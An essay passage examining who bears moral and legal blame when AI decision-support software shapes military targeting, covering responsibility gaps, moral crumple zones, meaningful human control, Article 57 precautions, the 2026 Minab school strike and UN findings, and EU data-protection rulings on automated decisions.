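The decision-maker deserves the most blame in version one, although it has the fewest deaths, because she knew how to avoid them. In version two she did not know about the sixth plan and could not have chosen it. In version three she could have found it in a menu, but she had no reason to open that menu, so it helped her little.

If the case were slightly different, she would be to blame for her ignorance. For example, a colleague might have complained the week before that the lists leave out slow plans. The list itself could also be a warning, since a careful officer who sees five plans that would each kill at least eight people might ask whether there are others, especially if asking takes one click.

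In every version of the case, the officer is responsible for deciding to attack. She could have refused all five plans, and if stopping the rockets did not justify eight deaths, the absence of the sixth plan from the list does not excuse them. If she would have found that plan by reading the messages herself, the software also made the outcome worse than it would have been without it.

### The responsibility gap

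In version two, the obvious person to blame for the missing plan is whoever set the 30-minute limit. But there would be no such person if the software had learned from past approvals that commanders seldom choose slow plans, and had gradually stopped showing them.

In one of Matthias's examples of a "responsibility gap", an elevator system that learns from the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since installation.

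Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, used this gap in responsibility to argue against autonomous weapons. He considered three candidates for blame. The programmers may have warned buyers about the system's limits, and they cannot predict what it will learn. The commander did not control its choice of target. The machine cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it. Sparrow thought that requiring human approval would avoid the problem for a while. But he noted that a version of the problem remains when a person makes the final decision but relies on AI, like a fighter pilot whose screen labels other aircraft as friend or foe.

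For an officer who chooses from a list, the argument could go as follows:

1. A war can be just only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths in it.
2. A person can fairly answer for a death only if she had control over it and knew, or should have known, how to avoid it.
3. The officer could not reach the harmless plan and had no reason to suspect that it existed.
4. The developers could not predict that the software would remove it, and had warned the army that good plans might be missing.
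5. The software cannot answer for anything.
6. Therefore nobody can fairly answer for the eight deaths.

Sparrow bases the first premise on respect. He writes that an army that kills without anyone taking responsibility treats its enemies like vermin, and that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He accepts that accidents happen in war, and objects only to weapons for which it is typically impossible to hold anyone responsible. His argument would therefore apply only if plans were often missing from the list, and there is no public figure for how often this happens.

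The conclusion is also too strong. The officer knew that her plan would probably kill eight people, so she can explain to their families why she chose it, but she can't answer for the absence of a better one. This gap in responsibility is narrower than the one Sparrow describes, though in this case the better plan would have saved all eight.

The fourth premise is the easiest to challenge. Developers who cannot predict a particular omission may still predict its type. If they train software on past approvals, they should expect it to reproduce the habits of past commanders. They could test this by adding good but slow plans to the data and counting how many the software displays. If neither the developers nor the army ran such a test, there are people to blame for the omission.

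### Accepting the risks of a tool

Another reply is that commanders who rely on a tool they cannot check take on its risks. If an artillery shell lands off target, the officer who ordered the shot remains responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly argue that someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin. *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2015) suggests that a person could accept responsibility in advance in exchange for the prestige of an office, even with no other link to the machine's actions.

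Sparrow finds the artillery comparison strange for weapons advertised as "smart". He also thinks it is unfair to punish officers for choices they did not control. This second objection is weaker for a prepared list, because nothing happens until the officer chooses.

An officer can accept a risk only if she has some idea of its size. Gunners can estimate how far their shells will stray, but an officer using planning software may not know whether the software's filter removes the best plan once in 1,000 lists or once in ten. She may be reckless if she asked how often this happens, got no answer and used the software anyway when she had other ways to plan. If her superiors ordered her to use it, more of the responsibility is theirs.

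Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a similar problem for pilots. A pilot should check before flying whether the aircraft's automated systems will let him do his duty in an emergency, because once the emergency starts it may be too late. But he has to rely on engineers and inspectors for much of that check, and if they fail him, they may be responsible instead. By the same reasoning, the general who buys targeting software has more plausibly accepted its risks than the captain who uses it, because the general can demand to see its error rates before signing the contract. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command can be used to determine who is responsible even for autonomous weapons.

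Accepting responsibility is also different from deserving blame. A minister who resigns over a subordinate's mistake may have done nothing wrong. Champagne and Tonkens's proposal would give the families someone to hold to account, but it would not make that person guilty.

### The comparison with human staffs

Human staffs have always filtered options. A general who receives three plans does not see the dozen her staff discarded, and people seldom call this a responsibility gap. Defenders of decision-support software can reasonably ask why it should be one when a program discards the plans.

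One difference is that the general can question a major on her staff. If she asks why nobody proposed waiting for the truck to leave, he may reply that he thought she wanted it destroyed by noon, and she can correct him. She can also blame him, which gives him a reason to mention a doubtful case before she asks.

But the major may hide his reasons. He may have dropped the plan because a rival suggested it, then say that it was too risky. He may not fully understand his own motives either. Matthias points out that people cannot look into each other's heads, so they use examinations, psychological tests and other social procedures instead. Software can be easier to examine because an engineer can change the time limit to 60 minutes, rerun the same case and see whether the sixth plan appears, but nobody can do this with the major. If the filter is learned, the engineer can still find out which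 plans it removes, though perhaps not why.

Software can also repeat one mistake on a much larger scale than a staff officer can. If 100 headquarters use the same filter and it screens out slow plans, all 100 lose them, whereas a major who dislikes slow plans affects only one headquarters. However, one correction to the filter can fix the problem everywhere.

The comparison with human staffs is a good argument that filtering does not by itself remove responsibility. But the major could answer for what he left out. If an army replaces him with software, it has to make somebody else answerable for the filter.

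### The moral crumple zone

While the responsibility gap concerns too little blame, Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, worries that too much falls on the nearest person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator takes the blame for a whole system's failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open, and the operators misread the situation and shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. Newspapers blamed the accident mainly on human error. But the control room had no direct display of an important water level, and managers had known for weeks about the filter problem that started the accident. Although the operators did make mistakes, Elish objects that the coverage concentrated on them and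 neglected the people who had designed and run the plant.

Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, and the press and plaintiffs blamed the machine and its manufacturer. Elish notes that the public learned of the accidents only after months of inquiries, and that the technicians could not have known about the fault unless patients reported pain. An operator is more likely to become a crumple zone, taking the blame for the system's failure, when an accident makes headlines immediately and the operator seems to have had a chance to prevent it.

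This works against the officer in version three. The system would have logged that she never opened the menu of removed plans, and the manufacturer could cite this even if nobody had told her about the time limit. Such a menu protects civilians only if staff have a reason and enough time to use it, and otherwise it may mainly shield the manufacturer from blame.

Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the car's own automatic braking was switched off. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators had found that the driver was looking at her phone, so someone in a moral crumple zone may still deserve some of the blame.

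### Experiments on blame

Elish chose famous accidents to illustrate an idea, so experiments are a better test of whether people generally blame the human more. In a 2020 study by Edmond Awad and colleagues, participants judged imagined crashes in cars with both a human and an automated driver. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more. When both did, they blamed the human more, as Elish's theory would predict.

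In 2021, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. An AI system had recommended either the standard treatment or an unusual one, and the doctor had either followed or rejected its advice. Participants judged doctors less harshly for following advice to give the standard treatment than for rejecting it. When the AI recommended the unusual treatment, doctors who rejected the advice and gave the standard one were not judged less harshly than those who followed it. A doctor who mainly wanted to avoid blame would therefore have little reason to overrule the AI.

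Gabriel Lima, Nina Grgić-Hlača and Meeyoung Cha (2021) ran two experiments on bail decisions, with 200 people in each. Participants blamed AI systems about as much as they blamed humans doing the same task, and expected both to justify their decisions. Apparently many people do not share Sparrow's view that it makes no sense to blame a machine, though some may have meant only that the machine had caused the harm.

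None of these experiments involved war or a hidden option. Researchers could show different groups versions two and three of the truck example and ask how much they blame the officer. If people blamed her far more in version three, this would suggest that an unused menu can create a moral crumple zone.

### The moral buffer

Operators may feel too little responsibility, even if the public blames them too much. Cummings calls an interface a moral buffer when it lets people distance themselves from the consequences of their actions. People tend to feel less responsible for a task when they work in a group, and Cummings suggests that they may treat the computer as another group member and leave part of the responsibility to it.

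Cummings's evidence is indirect. In Stanley Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s, an authority figure told participants to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. Cummings reports that 35% refused when that person was out of sight and 70% refused when they could see him. In the version with the 70% figure, participants had to press his hand onto a metal plate, so touch as well as sight probably made them refuse. The experiments tested distance from the victim and obedience to a person, rather than advice from a machine.

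Distance may also have benefits. The Lavender officer believed so, and preferred statistics to a grieving soldier's judgement. If a screen weakens anger as well as sympathy, it might prevent some killings and make others easier.

Cummings suggests that people might keep their sense of responsibility if a system needed fewer of them to make a decision. However, this would also leave fewer people to notice a mistake.

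### Many hands

When many people contribute to a harm, it can be hard to find one person whose part was decisive. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Elish recounts that Helen Nissenbaum listed it in 1996 as one of four barriers to accountability in computing. The others were bugs, people blaming the computer, and companies owning software without accepting liability for it.

In the truck example, an engineer wrote the time limit, a colonel approved it, an instructor left it out of the training, and the officer chose from the list. The first three can each say that one of the others could have prevented the deaths. This is true but a weak excuse, because one person's blame does not reduce another's. If two lifeguards ignore a drowning swimmer, both may be fully to blame. It is more useful to ask what each person could have changed, and what she knew or should have known.

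### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and diplomats who want limits on autonomous weapons often demand "meaningful human control". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that being in the loop is not enough for such control, because a person may have too little information or too few options to influence the result. They make the phrase more exact by proposing two necessary conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

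Tracking means that a system responds to the relevant facts and to people's moral reasons, and would still respond correctly if these were different. A system that checks for children at a target should report them if they are there and not if they aren't. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven contrast this with an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but detected snow in the background, so it was right only as long as the wolves stood in snow.

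The 30-minute filter in the truck example fails the tracking test because it would remove a slow plan whether that plan saved one life or a hundred. A filter that kept slow plans whenever they greatly reduced civilian harm would do better.

Tracing means that responsibility for the outcome leads back to at least one person who helped design or operate the system, even if that person was not in control at the last moment. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash, but she is responsible because she chose to drink. Similarly, a colonel who approved a filter without asking what it removed may be responsible for a strike months later. The Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025) also treats control as spread over the whole life of a system, from the decision to invest in it to the evaluation after its use.

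Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people may disagree about whose moral reasons a system should track, and that someone has to decide how reliable the system must be. They also say that a system under meaningful human control can still serve bad aims. If an army deliberately sets a filter to ignore civilian harm, the filter is doing what the people who set it wanted, and it is easy to find someone to blame.

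### The case for blaming integrators

Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2026), in *Integrators at war*, draw attention to integrators, the people who fit an AI system into an organisation by connecting it to existing technology and procedures, adapting it to its users and teaching them what its output means. Their job titles include project manager, systems engineer and lawyer. Public debate tends to concentrate on the people who build AI and those who use it. The preprint, *Integrators at War* (2025), notes that people commonly blame failures on "design faults" or "user error", which leaves integrators out.

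Müller and colleagues illustrate the problem with the US officials who discussed an attack on Yemen in a group chat on the messaging app Signal and added a journalist by mistake. The encryption worked, but one official's phone had stored the journalist's number under the wrong name after an automatic suggestion, and nobody had set up a way to check who was in the group. Müller and colleagues think a trained integrator would have noticed the risk.

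An integrator often meets the conditions for blame better than anyone else. In the truck example, whether the integrator chose the 30-minute limit or accepted it as a default, she could have changed it, and a test on past cases would have shown her which plans it removed. The developer may never have known how far ahead this army plans, and the officer didn't know the limit existed. Even if the integrator had good reasons for the limit, she should have told the users about it.

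Integrators also have less power than this suggests. Müller and colleagues note that the users may be politicians or senior officers, who can overrule integrators or dismiss those who are outside consultants, and that this inequality can discourage integrators from raising problems. Their paper concerns decisions to go to war, which involve more senior users than most targeting does, but a junior engineer who reports to a general is in a similar position. If she warned him that the filter removed good plans and he told her to leave it alone, he bears most of the blame. If the army held her responsible for the filter without giving her the authority to change it, she would replace the officer as the crumple zone, taking the blame for something she could not control.

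## What the law of armed conflict requires of the person who approves

An officer who deserves little moral blame for choosing from a bad list may still have broken the law. The law of armed conflict imposes specific duties on people who plan and approve attacks. These are set out most fully in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 57 does not mention software, but the ICRC holds that people bear these duties and cannot hand them over to a program.

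### Which states the rules bind

More than 170 states have ratified the Protocol, including Russia, China, Ukraine and Britain. The United States and Iran signed but never ratified it, and Israel did neither. Customary law still binds all three. It consists of rules that states follow because they believe the law requires them to, and the ICRC's 2005 study of it includes every duty in Article 57 discussed below.

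The United States accepts most of these duties as customary law. But in 1991 it told the ICRC that the duty in paragraph 3 to choose, among objectives that offer a similar advantage, the one that endangers civilians least was not customary. Of these duties, this one depends most directly on which options an officer sees.

### Article 57, duty by duty

Article 57 begins with a general duty to take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations. Boothby (2026), in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, reads this as covering everyone involved in an attack, from start to finish. If so, the duty covers people who maintain a target database or set a cut-off, even though they never approve a strike. Most of the article's more specific duties fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack".

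People who approve an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. An entry on a list is a reason to start verifying, but it cannot replace verification. In the earlier invented example, fewer than half of the people on the agency's list belonged to the group. The Protocol requires attackers who are in doubt to treat a person as a civilian and to presume that a school or house is not in military use. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it said that the rule about persons applies only if substantial doubt remains. The Pentagon's law of war manual has had its own version of the presumption since 2023. None of these texts defines the threshold of doubt as a percentage.

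What is feasible depends partly on the tools available. If software can compare old and new satellite images of a building in seconds, an officer who skips the comparison has less excuse than one who would have needed a day to do it. Good software can therefore raise the legal standard. It can also speed up the work until nobody has time to check, but lack of time is a weak excuse if the army itself set the quota of targets.

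The second duty concerns means and methods, such as the weapon, the direction of attack and the time of day. Software that compares a dozen munitions may find a less harmful one that a tired planner would have missed. But a program that lists aircraft and bombs without attack times leaves out one of the simplest precautions. Some buildings on the same block as the Minab school belonged to the Revolutionary Guard's navy and were lawful targets, according to an analysis by the legal forum Just Security. Attacking those buildings at night would have put far fewer children at risk than attacking on a school morning.

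The rule of proportionality prohibits planners from launching an attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The rule applies to each attack separately. If a list shows five plans and all five are expected to cause excessive harm, the least harmful is still unlawful, even if it looks moderate beside the others.

Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. New information therefore has to reach someone who can stop the attack. If phones are detected in a supposedly empty building ten minutes before a strike, software that alerts the duty commander helps her comply. Updating the building's entry doesn't help if nobody reopens it. Attackers have a separate duty to give civilians effective advance warning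 when circumstances permit, so the options should include a plan with a warning whenever one is possible.

### Choosing the least dangerous objective

Paragraph 3 applies "when a choice is possible" between several objectives. Suppose an army wants to stop supplies from reaching the front by rail, and the software leaves out any objective whose latest satellite image is more than 30 days old.

| Objective | Expected delay to supplies | Expected civilian deaths | On the officer's list? |
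|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge beside a market | 6 days | 12 | Yes |
| Fuel depot in a suburb | 5 days | 7 | Yes |
| Rail junction in open fields | 5 days | 0 | No |

The officer picks the depot, the safer of the two objectives on her list, but the army could have achieved the same delay without killing anyone. A proportionality review might not reveal the problem, because seven deaths may not be excessive in relation to a five-day delay.

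Whether the officer complied depends on what "possible" means. If it covers only the options on her screen, an army could avoid the duty by shortening its lists. If it covers every option that actually existed, she broke the rule without any way of knowing. Paragraph 3, unlike paragraph 2, doesn't specify who must choose, so a more workable reading places the duty on the army as a whole. The officer may then have done her part, but the people who wrote the 30-day rule have to explain why nobody took a new picture of the junction.

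On the American view, the United States would not owe this duty. It would still have to take feasible precautions, but the provision on means and methods mainly concerns how to attack an objective that somebody has already chosen.

### The reasonable military commander

Courts judge a commander's decision by the information available at the time. The rule goes back to the Hostages Trial of 1947 and 1948, in which an American tribunal at Nuremberg tried German generals. One of them, Lothar Rendulic, had ordered his troops to devastate the Norwegian province of Finnmark as they retreated in 1944, because he expected a Soviet pursuit that never came. The tribunal acquitted him on this charge, though it convicted him on others. It held that he could honestly have concluded, on the facts as they appeared to him, that military necessity required the destruction.

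In Rendulic, the tribunal excused a faulty conclusion if the commander reached it "after giving consideration to all the factors and existing possibilities". An officer who considers only a prepared list of five plans on her screen may not have met that condition.

Later bodies made the test less dependent on what the commander personally believed. In 2000, a committee advising the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia proposed a "reasonable military commander" standard. In its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the tribunal asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Britain's statement on ratifying the Protocol refers to information "reasonably available" to commanders, which may include much more than a decision-support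 system shows on screen.

An officer can rely on software and still meet this standard. Commanders have long relied on maps, radar and reports that they could not check themselves. If an army has tested a system in similar conditions, told its officers how often the system errs, and found that it makes fewer mistakes than the army's staff, an officer acts reasonably by following it after making the checks that time allows, even if it turns out to be wrong, and might find it harder to justify ignoring it.

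The officer's position is different if she knew the system's limits or could easily have found them. She may have seen an old date beside an entry, heard colleagues complain about missing plans, or known that the system was tested in different terrain or at a stricter cut-off. Even if the system has a good average record, she must still follow up a specific sign that it is wrong in this case. This applies even more to the general who introduced the system.

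A 1999 case shows how far relying on others has excused people in practice. During NATO's bombing campaign against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Intelligence officers had looked for a Yugoslav arms agency and marked the wrong building, and the databases of protected sites did not have the embassy's current address. The committee that proposed the reasonable commander standard advised against holding the aircrew responsible, because others had given them the wrong target, and against charging senior leaders, because another agency had misinformed them.

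The outdated entry for the Minab school is a close parallel, and the comparison favours the people who approved that strike. But the committee was advising a prosecutor rather than deciding a case, and its reasoning best fits an isolated error. It would be less convincing as a defence of a general who knew his databases were often out of date.

### Whether numbers displace judgement

The legal scholar Dorsey objects to quantifying proportionality even when the figures are accurate. Civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit, so nobody can calculate whether the harm is excessive in relation to the advantage. The law leaves this to the commander's judgement, which the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol ties to common sense and good faith. Software supplies what it can count, usually deaths, and tends to leave out displacement, mental harm and secondary explosions. Dorsey thinks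 commanders then anchor on the figure and come to treat it as the answer. The figure may also distract staff from the earlier duties, because they start asking whether the harm is under a limit when they should still be looking for ways to avoid it.

The best support for this argument is a practice older than current AI. US forces used non-combatant casualty cut-off values, which set the number of expected civilian deaths above which a commander needed higher approval. The reported figure during the 2003 invasion of Iraq was 30. The law professor Geoffrey Corn explains that these values were meant only to send difficult decisions to senior officers, not to define how much harm was lawful. Dorsey argues that a fixed number nevertheless makes harm below it seem acceptable. The Pentagon had dropped the values from its doctrine by 2018. Israeli officers have described limits of 15 or 20 civilian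 deaths in Gaza, which the IDF denies. If the officers' account is accurate, those limits would be a harsher version of the same practice.

Others think better information improves compliance. Without a casualty estimate from software, a commander has to make her own, and she may forget a family on the second floor. The law requires her to use the information reasonably available, and software can make more of it available. Investigators can also compare a recorded estimate with the actual deaths more easily than they can an intuition.

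In a 2020 experiment, the philosopher Daniel Statman and colleagues gave military officers and academic experts the same invented cases and found that they disagreed widely about how much civilian harm would be proportionate. This weakens the idea that numbers corrupt a judgement on which experienced people would otherwise agree. It also means that developers have no agreed answers on which to train a system.

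Dorsey accepts that software can inform a commander, and few defenders of these systems want a program to decide what is excessive. The two sides disagree mainly about whether people under pressure can use a program's output as information without treating it as the decision. An estimate of eight deaths is a factual claim that later evidence can correct, whereas a green label reading "proportionate" combines that claim with a moral and legal judgement without showing who made it. The experiments on anchoring give some reason to worry about plain estimates too, but they do not show that commanders with estimates cause more harm than those without them.

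### Why carelessness is often not a war crime

Rona (2026) points out in *The Iranian School Strike* that not every violation of the law of armed conflict is a war crime. This distinction matters for mistaken attacks. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* explains that a failure to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, although a gross failure can be evidence of what the attackers knew or intended.

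The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), generally requires intent and knowledge for a conviction. A person is guilty of attacking civilians or civilian objects only if she meant to attack them, and of a disproportionate attack only if she knew that the harm would be "clearly excessive", a higher threshold than the Protocol's "excessive". A mistake of fact is a defence if it means she lacked the required intent or knowledge, and the Statute does not require the mistake to be reasonable.

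The difficult cases involve recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. Negligence, by contrast, means failing to notice a risk that one should have noticed. In the Galić case, the Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness as sufficient for the crime of attacking civilians. The ICC's appeal judges have set a stricter test, under which the person must have foreseen the consequences as virtually certain. The table applies these standards to someone who approves a strike on a school.

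| What the officer believed | Did the attack break the law of armed conflict? | War crime if recklessness is enough? | War crime under the Rome Statute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is a school | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It may well be a school, but nobody has checked | Yes, if a check was feasible | Probably | Probably not |
| It is a barracks, because she skipped an easy check | Yes | No, if she was only careless | No |
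| It is a barracks, after every feasible check | Disputed, probably not | No | No |

A prepared list tends to move people from the second row, knowingly taking a risk, to the third, failing to notice it. If the software shows a confident label and no date, the officer may never suspect that she is taking a risk. Telling officers the system's error rate can have the opposite effect, because an officer who knows that one name in ten is wrong and approves a name without checking it has accepted a known risk.

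The person who approves the whole list is in an even more awkward position. If each name has a 10% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, a list of 100 names has a 99.997% chance of including at least one civilian (1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰). An attack on some civilian is therefore virtually certain, even though an attack on any particular one is not. A defence lawyer would reply that commanders can predict mistakes in every long campaign, and that predicting mistakes is different from intending them. This reply is strong if the army did everything feasible to find the errors, but weak if it decided not to look for them.

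National military law can punish carelessness more easily. *Minab revisited* (Lawyers, Guns & Money, 2026) quotes an analysis that suggests using Article 92 of the US military code, under which prosecutors would have to prove only that someone had a legal duty and culpably neglected it. Recent practice gives little reason to expect such a trial. After a US aircraft destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and killed 42 people, the Pentagon disciplined 16 service members but charged nobody with a crime. It said the attack was not a war crime because it was unintentional.

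### The UN mission's finding on Minab

The most serious official accusation so far comes from the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, three experts whom the UN Human Rights Council first appointed in 2022. They reported on 17 September 2026 that they had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab by carrying out an indiscriminate attack that killed civilians.

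The mission attributed the strike to the United States partly because no other party to the war has Tomahawk missiles. According to MyJoyOnline's *UN experts find ‘reasonable grounds’ to believe US strikes killed 177 civilians*, survivors described two hits on the school, so the mission also concluded that it was "the intended point of impact". That conclusion rules out a stray missile or damage from the attack on the neighbouring compound. The experts found no sign of military use and considered the building clearly identifiable as civilian.

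The UN mission's legal conclusion rests on recklessness. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* quotes the mission's claim that the United States directed the strikes at the building while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". The mission based this on the failure to update the intelligence and confirm that the target was military.

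That reasoning has a gap, because an individual's crime depends on what that person knew, even though a state can be responsible for failing to connect what its different offices know. The analyst who reportedly recognised the school in 2019 was not the person who approved the strike, and one person's knowledge cannot be added to another's decision to show that someone knew of the risk and accepted it. Investigators would have to find one person who did both, such as a commander who knew that the target files were out of date and ordered the strikes without a review.

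It is also unclear what the planners thought they were attacking. According to the mission, the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The officials who later spoke to Bloomberg emphasised the outdated intelligence. Both accounts may be true, but if planners had fresh intelligence about a visitor, somebody was looking at the site shortly before the strike and had a better chance to notice the playground.

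The mission called the strike "indiscriminate", a word that more often describes attacks with no specific target, although the missile was aimed at one particular building. Its reading makes sense if an attacker who has not properly checked a target cannot be said to be directing the attack at a military objective. *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (Rona, 2026), written by a lawyer who is not defending the strike, concludes that the report could have argued its case more convincingly.

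The White House dismissed the finding and said the Iranian regime was the only party to the conflict that had committed war crimes. The State Department said it gave the report no credibility because the administration had withdrawn from the Human Rights Council over what it called anti-American and antisemitic rhetoric. President Trump had said in June that "nobody" attacked the school on purpose. That may well be true, but denying intent does not rebut an accusation of recklessness.

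According to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the report is not legally binding, though courts might later use its evidence. "Reasonable grounds" means the investigators consider the allegation credible enough to justify further investigation, according to SABC News' *US may have committed 'war crimes' in Iran*. A criminal court would need proof beyond reasonable doubt. The ICC would also need jurisdiction, and neither the United States nor Iran is a member. Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction for this case, but that would expose its own officials to investigation.

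### Commanders, states and developers

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, military commanders can be guilty of crimes that their forces commit. The Rome Statute applies it to a commander who had effective control, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. The "should have known" standard covers careless commanders, but only if a subordinate has committed a crime. If the analyst and the officer made an honest mistake, there is no crime for which their commander can be held responsible. An error by the software does not meet this requirement either, because a program cannot commit a war crime.

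A commander who personally approves a reckless policy may be liable for that decision. An analysis of Minab in the legal outlet Lawfare therefore calls on investigators to examine whether Defense Secretary Hegseth's cuts to civilian protection helped make the attack possible.

A state is responsible for everything its armed forces do. If an attack breaks the law, the state owes reparation even if nobody involved committed a crime, whether the error came from a database, a filter or an officer. This makes state responsibility better suited than criminal law to harms caused by a complicated system.

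The law is hard to enforce. After the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner, Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, which can hear a case only if both states have consented. The two governments settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting liability. The United States has since ended a 1955 friendship treaty that Iran relied on in that case, so Iran would struggle to bring a similar case over Minab.

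Developers are harder to prosecute under these rules. The ICC can try individuals but not companies. An engineer who helped with a war crime could in principle be guilty as an accomplice, but the Statute requires that someone else committed the crime and, usually, that she acted for the purpose of making it easier. An engineer who wrote a careless filter years before the war meets neither condition.

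Civil claims have also failed. Families of the people killed on the airliner sued the US government and companies that helped build the combat system the Vincennes's crew used in deciding to fire. A US appeals court rejected the case in 1992 because American law bars claims over the armed forces' combat activities, and the court extended this protection to the manufacturers. Palantir could probably use the same defence.

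### Which rules cover the software itself

Article 57 applies whatever tools an officer uses. Rules that would require an army to examine the software before using it are much thinner.

Article 36 of the Protocol requires states to review the legality of any new "weapon, means or method of warfare". The Protocol does not define these terms, and lawyers disagree about whether they include software that only recommends. There is a good argument that a program that routinely determines which targets an army attacks is part of its method of warfare, but the argument is weak for a program that sorts documents. A legal review done at the time of purchase may also soon be out of date, because lowering a cut-off can double the number of people on a list without any change to the code.

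The United States is not bound by Article 36 but reviews its weapons under its own policies. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon allows for functions that point out possible targets to an operator or rank them by priority, so the directive covers such functions when they are part of a weapon, but not when they are in a separate planning program.

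Recent US defence acts have mostly followed this division. The act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about changes to the directive, and the act for 2025 requires regular reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The act for 2023 may have mattered more for target lists because it gave the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence a basis in law, though the Center's staff was still cut later.

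States met in Geneva in November 2026 for a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed formal negotiations on binding rules for autonomous weapons. About 100 countries supported such rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision.

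The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement". Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty. The ICRC wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest.

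Even a binding treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not cover Maven or Lavender, because the experts' working definition excludes programs that select targets but wait for an officer to approve each one, however little time the officer spends on it.

UN General Assembly resolutions have a wider scope but do not bind states. Resolution 79/239, passed in December 2024 by 159 votes to two, covers military AI in general and affirms that international law applies to it. A follow-up resolution a year later called for informal exchanges in Geneva during 2026. In October 2026, 163 states in the Assembly's disarmament committee supported a call for negotiations on autonomous weapons.

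The international text that deals most directly with decision support is a political declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed. It mentions decision-support systems and commits the states that endorsed it to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and the risk of automation bias. It has no inspectors or penalties, and states do not have to publish what they have done to comply.

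## When civilian law treats advice as the decision

The law of armed conflict places duties on the people who plan and approve an attack, whatever software advised them. European civilian law sometimes treats the advice itself as the decision. If a bank nearly always follows a credit score, the agency that calculated the score may legally have made the decision, even though the bank sends the refusal.

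Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The word "solely" seems to exempt every decision-support system, because a person always takes the last step.

Under guidelines that data protection authorities revised in 2018, a decision still counts as solely automated if an employee routinely applies the computer's result without any real influence on it. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached a similar conclusion about Uber, which had dismissed drivers after its software flagged them for fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court thought the staff's role was little more than symbolic.

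### The SCHUFA judgment

A woman in Germany failed to get a loan after SCHUFA, a private credit agency, gave the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

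The Court of Justice of the EU, in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), did not accept that answer. Article 22 applies only to solely automated decisions that significantly affect a person. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating how likely someone is to repay, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA did this automatically. The German court that referred the case had found that too low a score leads banks to refuse a consumer's loan "in almost all cases". Since the score played a determining role, the Court concluded that producing it was itself an automated decision.

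This reasoning made it unnecessary to examine whether the bank's staff read the file carefully or clicked a button, because SCHUFA had already made the decision that counted.

The Court also wanted to prevent a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, because it had decided nothing. The bank would have to explain its refusal but generally could not, because it does not know how SCHUFA calculates scores.

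Automated decisions of this kind are forbidden unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must at least be able to give her own view, contest the result and get a human to intervene. The Court left the German judges to decide whether a German law on credit scoring provided that authorisation.

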